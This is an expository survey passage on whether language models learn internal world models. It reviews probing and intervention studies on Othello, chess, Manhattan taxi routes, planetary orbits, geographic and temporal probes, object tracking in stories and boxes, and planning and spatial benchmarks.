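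Chess is harder than Othello because its pieces move in different ways and a network has to track where each one is. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model to predict the text of real chess games and found that it also represented the board internally. The model estimated the players' skill as well. Nobody had labelled the games for skill, but estimating it helps predict moves, since a beginner and a grandmaster will often play differently in the same position. The random Othello games contain no such skill signal, because their moves do not depend on who is playing.

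### Taxi routes and two tests of coherence

Most of the Othello work looks inside the network. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead tests whether a model's outputs are consistent with any single world.

They first showed why counting legal moves is not enough. Their example was a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full. Two different boards may also allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before their legal moves differ.

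Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations, using two tests:

1. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. They called this compression.
2. If two sequences lead to different states, some continuations are possible after one but not the other, and the model should tell them apart. They called this distinction.

Their main example was Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. They took pickup and drop-off points from real taxi rides and turned each trip into a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southeast". They trained one model on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes on maps with distances altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks around the city.

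All three models did very well by the usual standards. Nearly every predicted turn was possible, and between 96% and 99% of complete routes were valid. The first model found the shortest route for 97% of trips between points that were not paired in its training data. A linear probe could read the current intersection from the activations with over 90% accuracy.

The new tests gave different results. The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's turn with another possible one, then checked whether the model still reached the destination. They ran the same tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT, replacing the network's move with another legal one. The last column of the table shows results when each turn or move had a 10% chance of being randomly replaced.

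| Training data | Compression | Distinction (share of true differences found) | Valid routes or games with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by a detour, the share of valid routes from the first taxi model fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so roughly a third of trips of that length would include at least one detour. About the same share of trips failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

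Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. They kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever possible. When a route included an impossible turn, they added whichever new street would make most of the remaining directions work. The map for the random-walk model had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over one another.

This drawing shows the streets that the model's routes would require, not a map found inside the network, and every wrong turn adds a false street. To allow for this, the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct routes, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. The model's mistakes were therefore not just random slips, but the drawing does not show what caused them.

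### How strict should the test be?

A linear probe recovers the current location from the random-walk model 99% of the time, and the model handles detours well, but it fails the compression test for half of the states. A pair of sequences fails that test if the model rejects any one of 30 sampled continuations. Each continuation has 30 turns, so the model makes 900 judgements per pair, and a disagreement rate below 0.1% would be enough to fail half the pairs.

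This is the same effect as exact-match scoring on a long answer. When the researchers compared only the next turn, the random-walk model scored 100%. But changing the number of sampled continuations made little difference to the score. If the disagreements were rare and evenly spread, fewer samples would have raised it considerably, so the failures were probably concentrated in particular situations that the model consistently handled badly.

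Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition allows approximate agreement, so under it the random-walk model arguably represents location. But the model does not reliably treat two routes that end at the same place as equivalent. Whether that counts as a world model depends partly on the use. It would be enough for giving directions most of the time, but a scientist trying to recover an unknown street map from the model would get many streets wrong.

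Large language models showed a similar gap on logic puzzles. Vafa and colleagues gave them clues about where three people were sitting, and GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating plans, it often judged different further clues to be possible, and it scored only 0.21 on the compression measure, which tests for this consistency.

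### Training data, size and training method

For both games and routes, models trained on random behaviour did better than models trained on sensible behaviour. Random walks include positions that a driver reaches only after a wrong turn, while shortest routes almost never do. Championship players similarly avoid most bad positions, so their games contain few examples for a network to learn from.

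But the amount of data may matter just as much, because the random datasets were also far larger. The taxi data included 91 million random walks and only 2.9 million shortest routes, and there were about 180 times as many random Othello games as championship ones. With 200,000 random games, the models that Yuan and Søgaard trained from scratch chose illegal moves 14% to 21% of the time, so randomness does not make up for a small dataset. In a fair comparison, models would be trained on equal numbers of both kinds of game and tested on the same positions.

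The effect of model size depends on what researchers enlarge. Yuan and Søgaard found that larger models made fewer illegal moves when all were trained on the same 20,000 games. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi experiment and found that adding layers helped substantially, while widening them hardly helped. It also changed the test trips so that none required longer planning than the training trips, because failures on the original test could reflect bad planning rather than a bad map.

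Another possible cause is that next-token prediction trains models to predict only one step ahead. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained models to predict several future tokens at once. Two routes to the same place have the same possible continuations, so this training should make their representations more similar. On graphs resembling street networks, the similarity between the activations for two such routes rose from 0.22 with ordinary training to 0.32 when models predicted four tokens.

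The method also created a new problem. In a small example, the training data contained only two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Training a model to predict two steps ahead taught it that both C and D lead to E, but also strengthened a link from A to D, which neither route contained. Zhong and colleagues reduced such false shortcuts by also training the model to predict its own later activations along the real route. They also report better resistance to disturbances on the Manhattan data, so at least part of the original failure came from the training method.

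### Planets and the inductive bias probe

Someone who has learned how a domain works should be able to apply that knowledge to a new question. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton explained the same orbits by a force, and his explanation also applied to problems Kepler's ellipses did not cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them.

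Their method is the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when a few examples fit many. The researchers make up a small dataset in which the answer depends only on the true state, fine-tune the model on it, and see how the model extends the pattern to new cases. They repeat this with many datasets. With a limited number of states and yes-or-no answers, there are two scores:

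$$R = P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \varphi(x)=\varphi(x')\big)$$

$$D = P\big(\hat m(x)\neq\hat m(x') \mid \varphi(x)\neq\varphi(x')\big)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two sequences, $\varphi$ gives the true state each sequence leads to, and $\hat m$ is the fine-tuned model's answer. $R$ is high if sequences that reach the same state get the same answer, and $D$ is high if sequences that reach different states often get different answers. The researchers rescale both so that 0 means no information and 1 is perfect. For orbits, where states vary continuously, they instead compare the model's answers with those of a simple method that is given the true state.

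The orbit model had 109 million parameters and learned from ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. But when the researchers fine-tuned it on simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, it gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force. Given the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they used software to search for a formula that fit the model's predictions. Newton's law says that force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the software found five different formulas. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$,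 which does not include distance. When the software was given predictions from a simple method that had the true masses and positions, it found Newton's law every time.

A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a heavy star, so no model could infer that mass from the path. One possible objection is that this made the test impossible. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this in the formula test by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the two paths together reveal both masses, and the results were nearly the same.

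Three leading language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took a small version of the test. Each received 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, and had to fill in the remaining force values. Most of the results were poor. The prompt did not say that the values were forces, so the models had to work out what the quantity was as well as calculate it.

### A second look at Othello

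Vafa and colleagues also applied the inductive bias probe to Othello. Their transformer chose legal moves 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.70 for $R$ and 0.62 for $D$. An identical network with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning Othello did not make the network more likely to use the board in a new task.

This result and the editing experiments can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. In the probe, each board has a random label, so the label of one board can't be used to predict the label of another that differs by a single disc. A network that represents the board square by square will tend to predict the same label for both, which lowers $D$. The network also represents other things, such as which discs the latest move flipped, so two games that reach the same board can produce different activations. Fine-tuning on 100 examples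 may make the network's predictions depend on those differences, which would lower $R$.

More natural questions gave a different result. When fine-tuned to say which player had more discs, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the network with no Othello training. The figures were 96.5% and 85.5% for saying which half of the board held more black discs. Learning to predict moves had given the transformer information about the board that it could reuse.

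Models fine-tuned to draw the whole board often drew one that was wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves. The transformer was also more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves. A model trained only to predict moves may recover just enough of the board to do so.

The scoring also affects how complete the board looks. A probe that gets 99.6% of squares right would get all 64 right only about 77% of the time if its errors were independent.

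### Kepler or Newton?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), the main reply to the orbit study, traced the failure to design choices. The original model cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so it had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins were close together. It only partly succeeded. The best linear estimate of position from its tokens had an R² of about 0.86, which was too rough to calculate distances reliably, let alone a force that depends on them.

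Smaller vocabularies made the map easier to learn. In a one-dimensional version of the problem, doubling the number of bins meant a model needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Liu and colleagues also tried giving the model ordinary coordinates instead of tokens. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding noise to the positions during training fixed this, and the model then made more accurate predictions than the version with tokens.

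The model still did not learn Newton's physics. With 100 past positions to work from, it represented the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When the researchers let it see only the last two positions, it represented the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the properties of the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

The result with two positions is less of a discovery than it sounds. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

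$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\vec r_t$ is the planet's current position and $\vec a$ is its acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. The model already has the two positions, so acceleration is the only thing left for it to work out, and anyone could recover it from the output by subtraction. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not call such a representation emergent, because the task itself requires it. The experiment shows that a designer can push a model towards Newton's description, but not that the model would find it unaided.

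Training a model only to predict orbits may not favor Newton's laws over Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses. The version given 100 past positions made better long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise. An ellipse also accurately describes every orbit in the training data, so by that standard the model has a world model, one based on Kepler's ellipses.

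A model based on ellipses and a model based on forces make different predictions when planets pull strongly on one another, because the planets' paths are then no longer ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based model would cope with situations so unlike its training data. Researchers could test this by training both models on single planets and then adding a second planet heavy enough to disturb the first.

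## World models in language models trained on ordinary text

Researchers can check parts of what models learn from ordinary text, even though it has no complete reference to check against like the board in Othello. For example, cities have known coordinates, and a short story can specify exactly where each object ends up.

### Maps and timelines

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from language models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 and Pythia models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of its name. They did the same with the death years of 37,539 historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and several smaller sets of places and headlines.

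For the largest Llama-2 model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places excluded from its training data, and 84% in death years. The figure was only 36% for places within New York City, many of which are obscure. Accuracy rose smoothly with model size.

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that their result could arise even if a model stored only which country each place is in. The probe could learn where the countries are and put every city in the middle of its country. Barenholtz (2026) found in *World Properties without World Models* that giving every place the average coordinates of its true country accounts for 96% of the variation in latitude and 97% in longitude, more than any of the Llama-2 probes. A probe can therefore score highly even if the model stores nothing more precise than each place's country.

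One way to test whether a model has a real map is to leave a whole country out of the probe's training. For each city, Gurnee and Tegmark measured the error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to the city's true position than it put the city itself. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the probe's training included no places from the city's country. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Barenholtz ran a harder test that left out whole continents, and the probes did worse than a baseline that gave every place the same average location.

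Barenholtz objects mainly that simple word statistics already contain much of the map. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which words tend to appear near a given word. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, with no neural network processing the name, and trained the same kind of probe on these averages. A second set had one vector per Wikipedia article, so different places with the same name had separate vectors. The table compares them on the same places and people.

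| Input to the probe | Latitude / longitude (R²) | Median error | Year of death (R²) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Static vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

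The article vectors match Pythia's R² on places, but Pythia's typical error is half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places predicted to be on the wrong continent can outweigh many good predictions. The article vectors also have an advantage because each one already belongs to a known place, while a language model has to infer from the name which place is meant.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains where such maps come from. How often two place names appear together depends mainly on how far apart the places are. The paper proves that this pattern is enough to arrange the word vectors of place names like a map, and finds similar arrangements in larger language models. Dates form a line for the same reason, and repeating periods such as the months form a circle.

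This blurs Gurnee and Tegmark's contrast between "superficial statistics" and a model of the real world. Geography shapes what people write, so a map recovered from word statistics can be accurate. But much of the rough map would not count as a "learned" world model under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, because averaging fixed word vectors already produces it.

Llama-2 represents some detail finer than country membership. Barenholtz removed everything in the 7-billion-parameter model's activations that could be predicted linearly from a place's country. A new probe trained on what was left still ordered places within their countries moderately well, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing what the static vectors could predict as well lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of the extra detail does not come from the simplest word associations.

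These probe scores don't show that a model uses the map. Gurnee and Tegmark's most direct evidence of use comes from a single neuron in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, whose activity followed the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and held the neuron at different values. Changing the neuron's value could change the predicted decade for all three titles they tried (a song, a film and a book).

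That experiment shows that the model can use a position in time to recall a date. A model with a usable timeline should also be able to draw conclusions that nobody has written down, such as whether two obscure people could have met. Elhelo and colleagues found that a model can often give a fact in one format but not another, which is a reason not to assume it can draw such conclusions. Gurnee and Tegmark claimed only to have found basic ingredients of a world model and left open how the model uses them.

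### Directions between objects

Tehenan and colleagues, whose search for directions such as "above" and "below" was described earlier, studied how a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model handles the positions of objects in invented scenes. The model could not have learned these positions in advance, whereas it could have learned the position of Paris from thousands of documents. The researchers combined 61 objects and six relations into short descriptions, such as a cup above a table with a book to the left of the cup.

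Linear probes identified the spatial relations almost perfectly. This is weak evidence of a world model, because the text states each relation and a program could find it by searching for words such as "above". The geometry of the activations is more informative. If the model represents relations as directions in activation space, adding the directions for "above" and "right" should give the direction for "diagonally above and to the right".

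In the full activations, the sum and the actual direction were about 67 degrees apart on average. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to 90 degrees apart, so the match was loose but closer than expected by chance. When the researchers kept only the few dimensions that best captured the relations, the angle fell to about 6 degrees. A small part of the activations therefore follows the spatial pattern closely, although small angles are more likely to arise by chance in so few dimensions.

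They then pushed the activations along one of the spatial directions and asked the model where the object was. Its answer matched the new direction in 74.3% of 600 trials, but the rate varied widely by direction: 100% for "above", "below" and "left", 79% for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind".

Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is spread over several tokens, but that does not explain why "behind", a single word, did so much worse. The successes may also have a simpler explanation, which is that pushing the activations towards "above" just makes the model more likely to write that word, without moving the object in any internal scene. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the model a question that depends on the object's new position but does not name it. If the book is beside the cup and the push moves the cup from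 below the shelf to above it, a model with a spatial scene should also change its answer about where the book is relative to the shelf.

The experiment also uses only static descriptions, so it tests whether the model represents an arrangement but not whether it can update one when something moves.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, studied grounding, the ability to connect a word to the thing it refers to, which critics say text-only models lack. They asked whether text alone might teach a model how the words in a domain relate to one another, so that a few examples would be enough to connect them all to a world. They drew small grids in text, gave examples of what a direction word such as "left" meant in them, and then tested the model on related words such as "right".

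*Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (2023) describes evidence that GPT-3 can ground spatial terms and compass directions in a text grid. The largest model tested learned the words it had examples for and also handled several it had no examples for, while smaller models struggled.

A model might pass such a test by remembering grids from its training text, where north is nearly always at the top. Researchers can control for this by rotating the grid, so that "north" means right, "east" means down, and every other direction turns by the same amount. A model that has learned how the directions relate can work out the rest from a few examples, while one that relies on memories of ordinary maps would get them wrong. If the researchers instead assign the words at random, knowing how the directions normally relate no longer helps.

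The result is relevant to Bender and Koller's octopus, which learned only from messages. If the octopus had learned how the islanders' words relate to one another, it might need to see only a few objects to work out many of the others. But a grid of characters is still text, and connecting "left" to a position in a row of symbols is a much smaller step than recognising a coconut.

### Where the key is

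If a character takes the only item out of a box, a reader knows that the box is empty, even if the story never says so. Researchers call this entity tracking. Early tests used lists of numbered boxes, with instructions such as "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1." Text-only models with up to 175 billion parameters failed these tests. Later studies found robust tracking only in models with billions of parameters and extensive training on computer code.

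In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) suspected that these tests were too much like running a program. They generated short stories about people tidying their rooms. In one, Sophia puts a key into a blue basket, where she notices a photo. She moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag, then glances out of the window. The question is where the key is. The stories had five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places.

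The researchers asked the question in two ways. In the explicit test, the model or person had to name the place. In the implicit test, where guessing would score 50%, people chose between two options, and the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to two continuations of the story, one in which the character later takes the object from the right place and one in which the character takes it from a wrong place.

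The researchers recruited 48 native English speakers, who had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. After people who scored below 50% on a task were excluded, the average was 75.3% on the explicit test and 79.3% on the implicit one. Scores fell as the stories became more complex, from 87.2% to 65.0% on the explicit test. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference.

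On the implicit test, the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) scored 53.5%. With 550 questions, that score is hard to distinguish from guessing. Scores rose with every increase in model size, reaching the human level at 410 million parameters and 89.6% at 12 billion. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters, made almost no mistakes even on the hardest stories.

The paper's title uses "emerges", and the ability does seem to be absent in the smallest model and present in larger ones, as Wei and colleagues' definition requires. But it improved gradually with model size, without a sudden jump, even though each question was scored as simply right or wrong. The exception was a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which did worse than the 13-billion-parameter version. Drożdż and Heilbron suspect that changes to its training caused this.

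The models did not seem to rely on knowing which objects usually go where. When the researchers replaced the names of ordinary objects with invented words such as "kel" or improbable ones such as "volcano" and "happiness", accuracy stayed within three percentage points.

The comparison with people is less impressive than the paper's title suggests. People read each story under time pressure before answering, while a model can access every earlier word when it answers. The result shows that these models track objects better than people who read quickly, but not that they would do better than people who could check the text.

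A model could also solve the example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print by finding the last sentence that describes the object being moved and giving the destination named there, without representing the whole room. This rule would fail if a character put a key in a box and then carried the box to the kitchen, so stories with moving containers would better test whether a model keeps track of the scene. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that their results do not identify the method a model uses.

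### Collecting the answer when someone asks

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked inside three models, mainly CodeLlama-13B, as they solved the numbered-box task. Each problem listed the contents of seven boxes, described objects being added, removed or moved, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

The model seems to collect the contents of a box when asked about it, without keeping a running account of all seven. If it updated a list after each instruction, as a person might, a probe at the end of the text should be able to identify which box every object was in. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% for guessing. Probes that tested only whether an object was in the box being asked about were right nearly 90% of the time, against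 50% for guessing.

The model appeared to gather the relevant information in parallel, rather than work through the instructions one after another in successive layers. If it had replayed the changes in order, probes for earlier contents of the box would have peaked in earlier layers, but they did not.

Tang and colleagues traced how language models track objects in boxes by swapping activations between related problems and observing how the answers changed. When someone in the text puts an object in a box, some attention heads link the object to the box number. At the end of the text, other heads use the box number in the question to find the position of the linked object, and later heads copy the object into the answer.

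Removal works differently, and less well. The model attaches a "removed" tag to the object, which makes the object less likely to appear in answers about any box. This shortcut never causes a mistake in the original test, because each object appears only once. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three new situations, and it did. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object.

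| Situation | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | Box 3 still contains the hat | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | Box 3 still contains a pill | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | Box 0 contains the peach | 62% | 1% |

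The first situation is the weakest evidence, because a person might also assume the instruction named the wrong box. The second is clearer evidence, because removing one pill should not affect another, and the larger model still got this wrong about a quarter of the time.

These results show the value of looking inside a model. High scores on the original test were consistent with tracking the boxes correctly, so nobody would have noticed the shortcut from the scores alone. But the experiment covers only models that answer immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning can list the boxes after each instruction and read the list back, so it doesn't have to keep everything in its activations.

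Othello-GPT, by contrast, represents the whole board after every move. The difference may come from what each model has to predict. Any square on an Othello board could matter for the next move, while a model can predict most text without tracking most of the objects the text mentions. Tang and colleagues similarly suggest that training encourages models to compute only what they need for the task.

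*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) reports the same pattern in a transformer trained on artificial programs that move a robot around a grid. The training text gave examples of the grid before and after each program ran, but not the steps in between. Probes could still read those intermediate states from the model's activations, and their accuracy increased as training went on. The model needs to represent where the previous commands have left the robot in order to write the next command correctly. The result shows that prediction can teach a model to represent these states, but because the domain was small and artificial, as with Othello, it is weaker evidence about what models learn from ordinary text.

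### A chain of two facts

A model can answer some questions only by combining facts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might have answered "Austin" because Dallas and Austin often appear together, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

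The researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, using units called features, which tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. They then traced which features activated which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin was also active, so the model used both methods at once.

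A substitute can differ from the original network, so the researchers also tested the explanation on the model itself. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the model used that activity to find the capital, whereas a probe could have shown only that "Texas" was readable from the activations. It also shows that the second step still worked when the researchers changed the result of the first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise treats finding a circuit and verifying its effects as separate steps.

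This is better evidence of internal reasoning than a correct answer would be, but it covers only two well-known facts and one kind of question. According to Tang and colleagues, a study by Mamidanna and colleagues found that language models did not compute intermediate answers when solving multi-step mathematics questions. Models may therefore reason in steps on some tasks but not others, and they can give the right answer without the steps a person would expect.

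### Planning and spatial tests in 2026

Failures at planning were once a standard argument that language models lack world models. A common test was Blocksworld, on which models from 2023 did badly. The model must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time, and every move has to be possible in the current arrangement, so a mistake about which block is on top can ruin the whole plan.

That argument is out of date. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched a strong conventional planning program on standard tests. They solved Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and some of their valid plans across the tests ran to 1,194 steps. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 difficult Blocksworld problems, while two conventional planners solved 22 and 13 within five minutes.

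A model can solve any Blocksworld problem without much foresight by putting every block on the table and then building the target stacks from the bottom. But to follow this method through hundreds of moves, it still has to keep an accurate record of where the blocks are, either in its activations or in its written reasoning.

Text-based spatial tests show a similar change. Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026), in *Grid Spatial Understanding*, found that most models could handle basic grids but struggled to take the viewpoint of someone moving through one, or to recognise a three-dimensional shape from its coordinates. The newest leading models solved these tasks but might still fail harder versions. Exposure to images did not give models a general understanding of space that helped on the tests.

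Some failures reveal little about what models lack, because people fail too. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning from written descriptions in eight languages. Models' scores fell sharply on one set of hard questions, but in a small trial under the same conditions, native speakers answered none of those questions correctly in any language. The paper attributes this to the limits of working memory.

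The clearest remaining gap is in tests that use pictures. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models understand properties that survive bending and stretching, such as whether two loops are linked or whether a sheep can escape through an opening in a fence. Some tasks asked questions about a picture, and others required a series of actions, such as turning pieces of pipe until they all connected. The table shows average scores for three OpenAI models.

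| Model | Questions | Planning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18.6% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Random choices | 7.9% | 0.5% |

People scored between 83% and 100% on every task in an earlier version of the test. GPT-6 Astra still scores well below that, but its scores are more than double those of GPT-5.6-Sol. All 13 models that Ge and colleagues tested did better on questions than on planning. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 62% of the questions about knots and linked loops, but untangled a set of ropes only 21% of the time.

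The tasks begin with a picture, so a model may misread how the ropes are arranged and then reason correctly from that mistake. These systems were also trained on images and on solving problems. Neither their successes nor their failures can show what a model learns from predicting text alone.

### No world model, or one that goes unused

A wrong answer can mean that a model has no representation of the situation, or that it has one and does not use it. These two problems need different remedies. A model with no representation should keep failing however someone words the question, while a model that has one may succeed with a different prompt, after a little further training, or when researchers change its activations.

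Small models that answer questions about compass directions look like the first case. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) found that fine-tuned models could pass a particular test, but only if the prompts followed a rigid form. Mentioning an unusual activity, such as unicycling, could make them answer incorrectly. The paper concludes that the models had learned where prepositions and verbs tend to appear and had no internal map. It leaves open whether larger models have one.

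The stories about tidying up are an example of the second case. Instruction tuning raised the OLMo 2 models' scores by up to 52 percentage points when they had to name an object's location. It did not improve their scores when the researchers compared the probabilities of two continuations, and sometimes lowered them slightly. Before tuning, the models could already distinguish the right location from the wrong one, but could not reliably name it when asked.

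Researchers can also test directly for a gap between representing the state and using it. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) sets out to take models that plan well and also ask them whether a given action is allowed and probe their activations for the state of the blocks. If a probe finds the correct state in a model that answers incorrectly about the action, the fault lies in how the model uses the state.

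Both faults can occur in the same model, as in the task with numbered boxes. When CodeLlama-13B processed an instruction to remove an object, probes could read from its activations which box the object had left, but the model relied on a cruder tag that suppressed the object in every box. In failures where two boxes had each held a pill and the model left out the remaining one, erasing the tag restored the pill 73% of the time, so in those cases the model had the right information and the tag was blocking it. When a peach was removed and later put in another box, erasing the tag worked only 24% of the time. Those cases also require the model to represent which instruction came last, and erasing the tag doesn't add that information.
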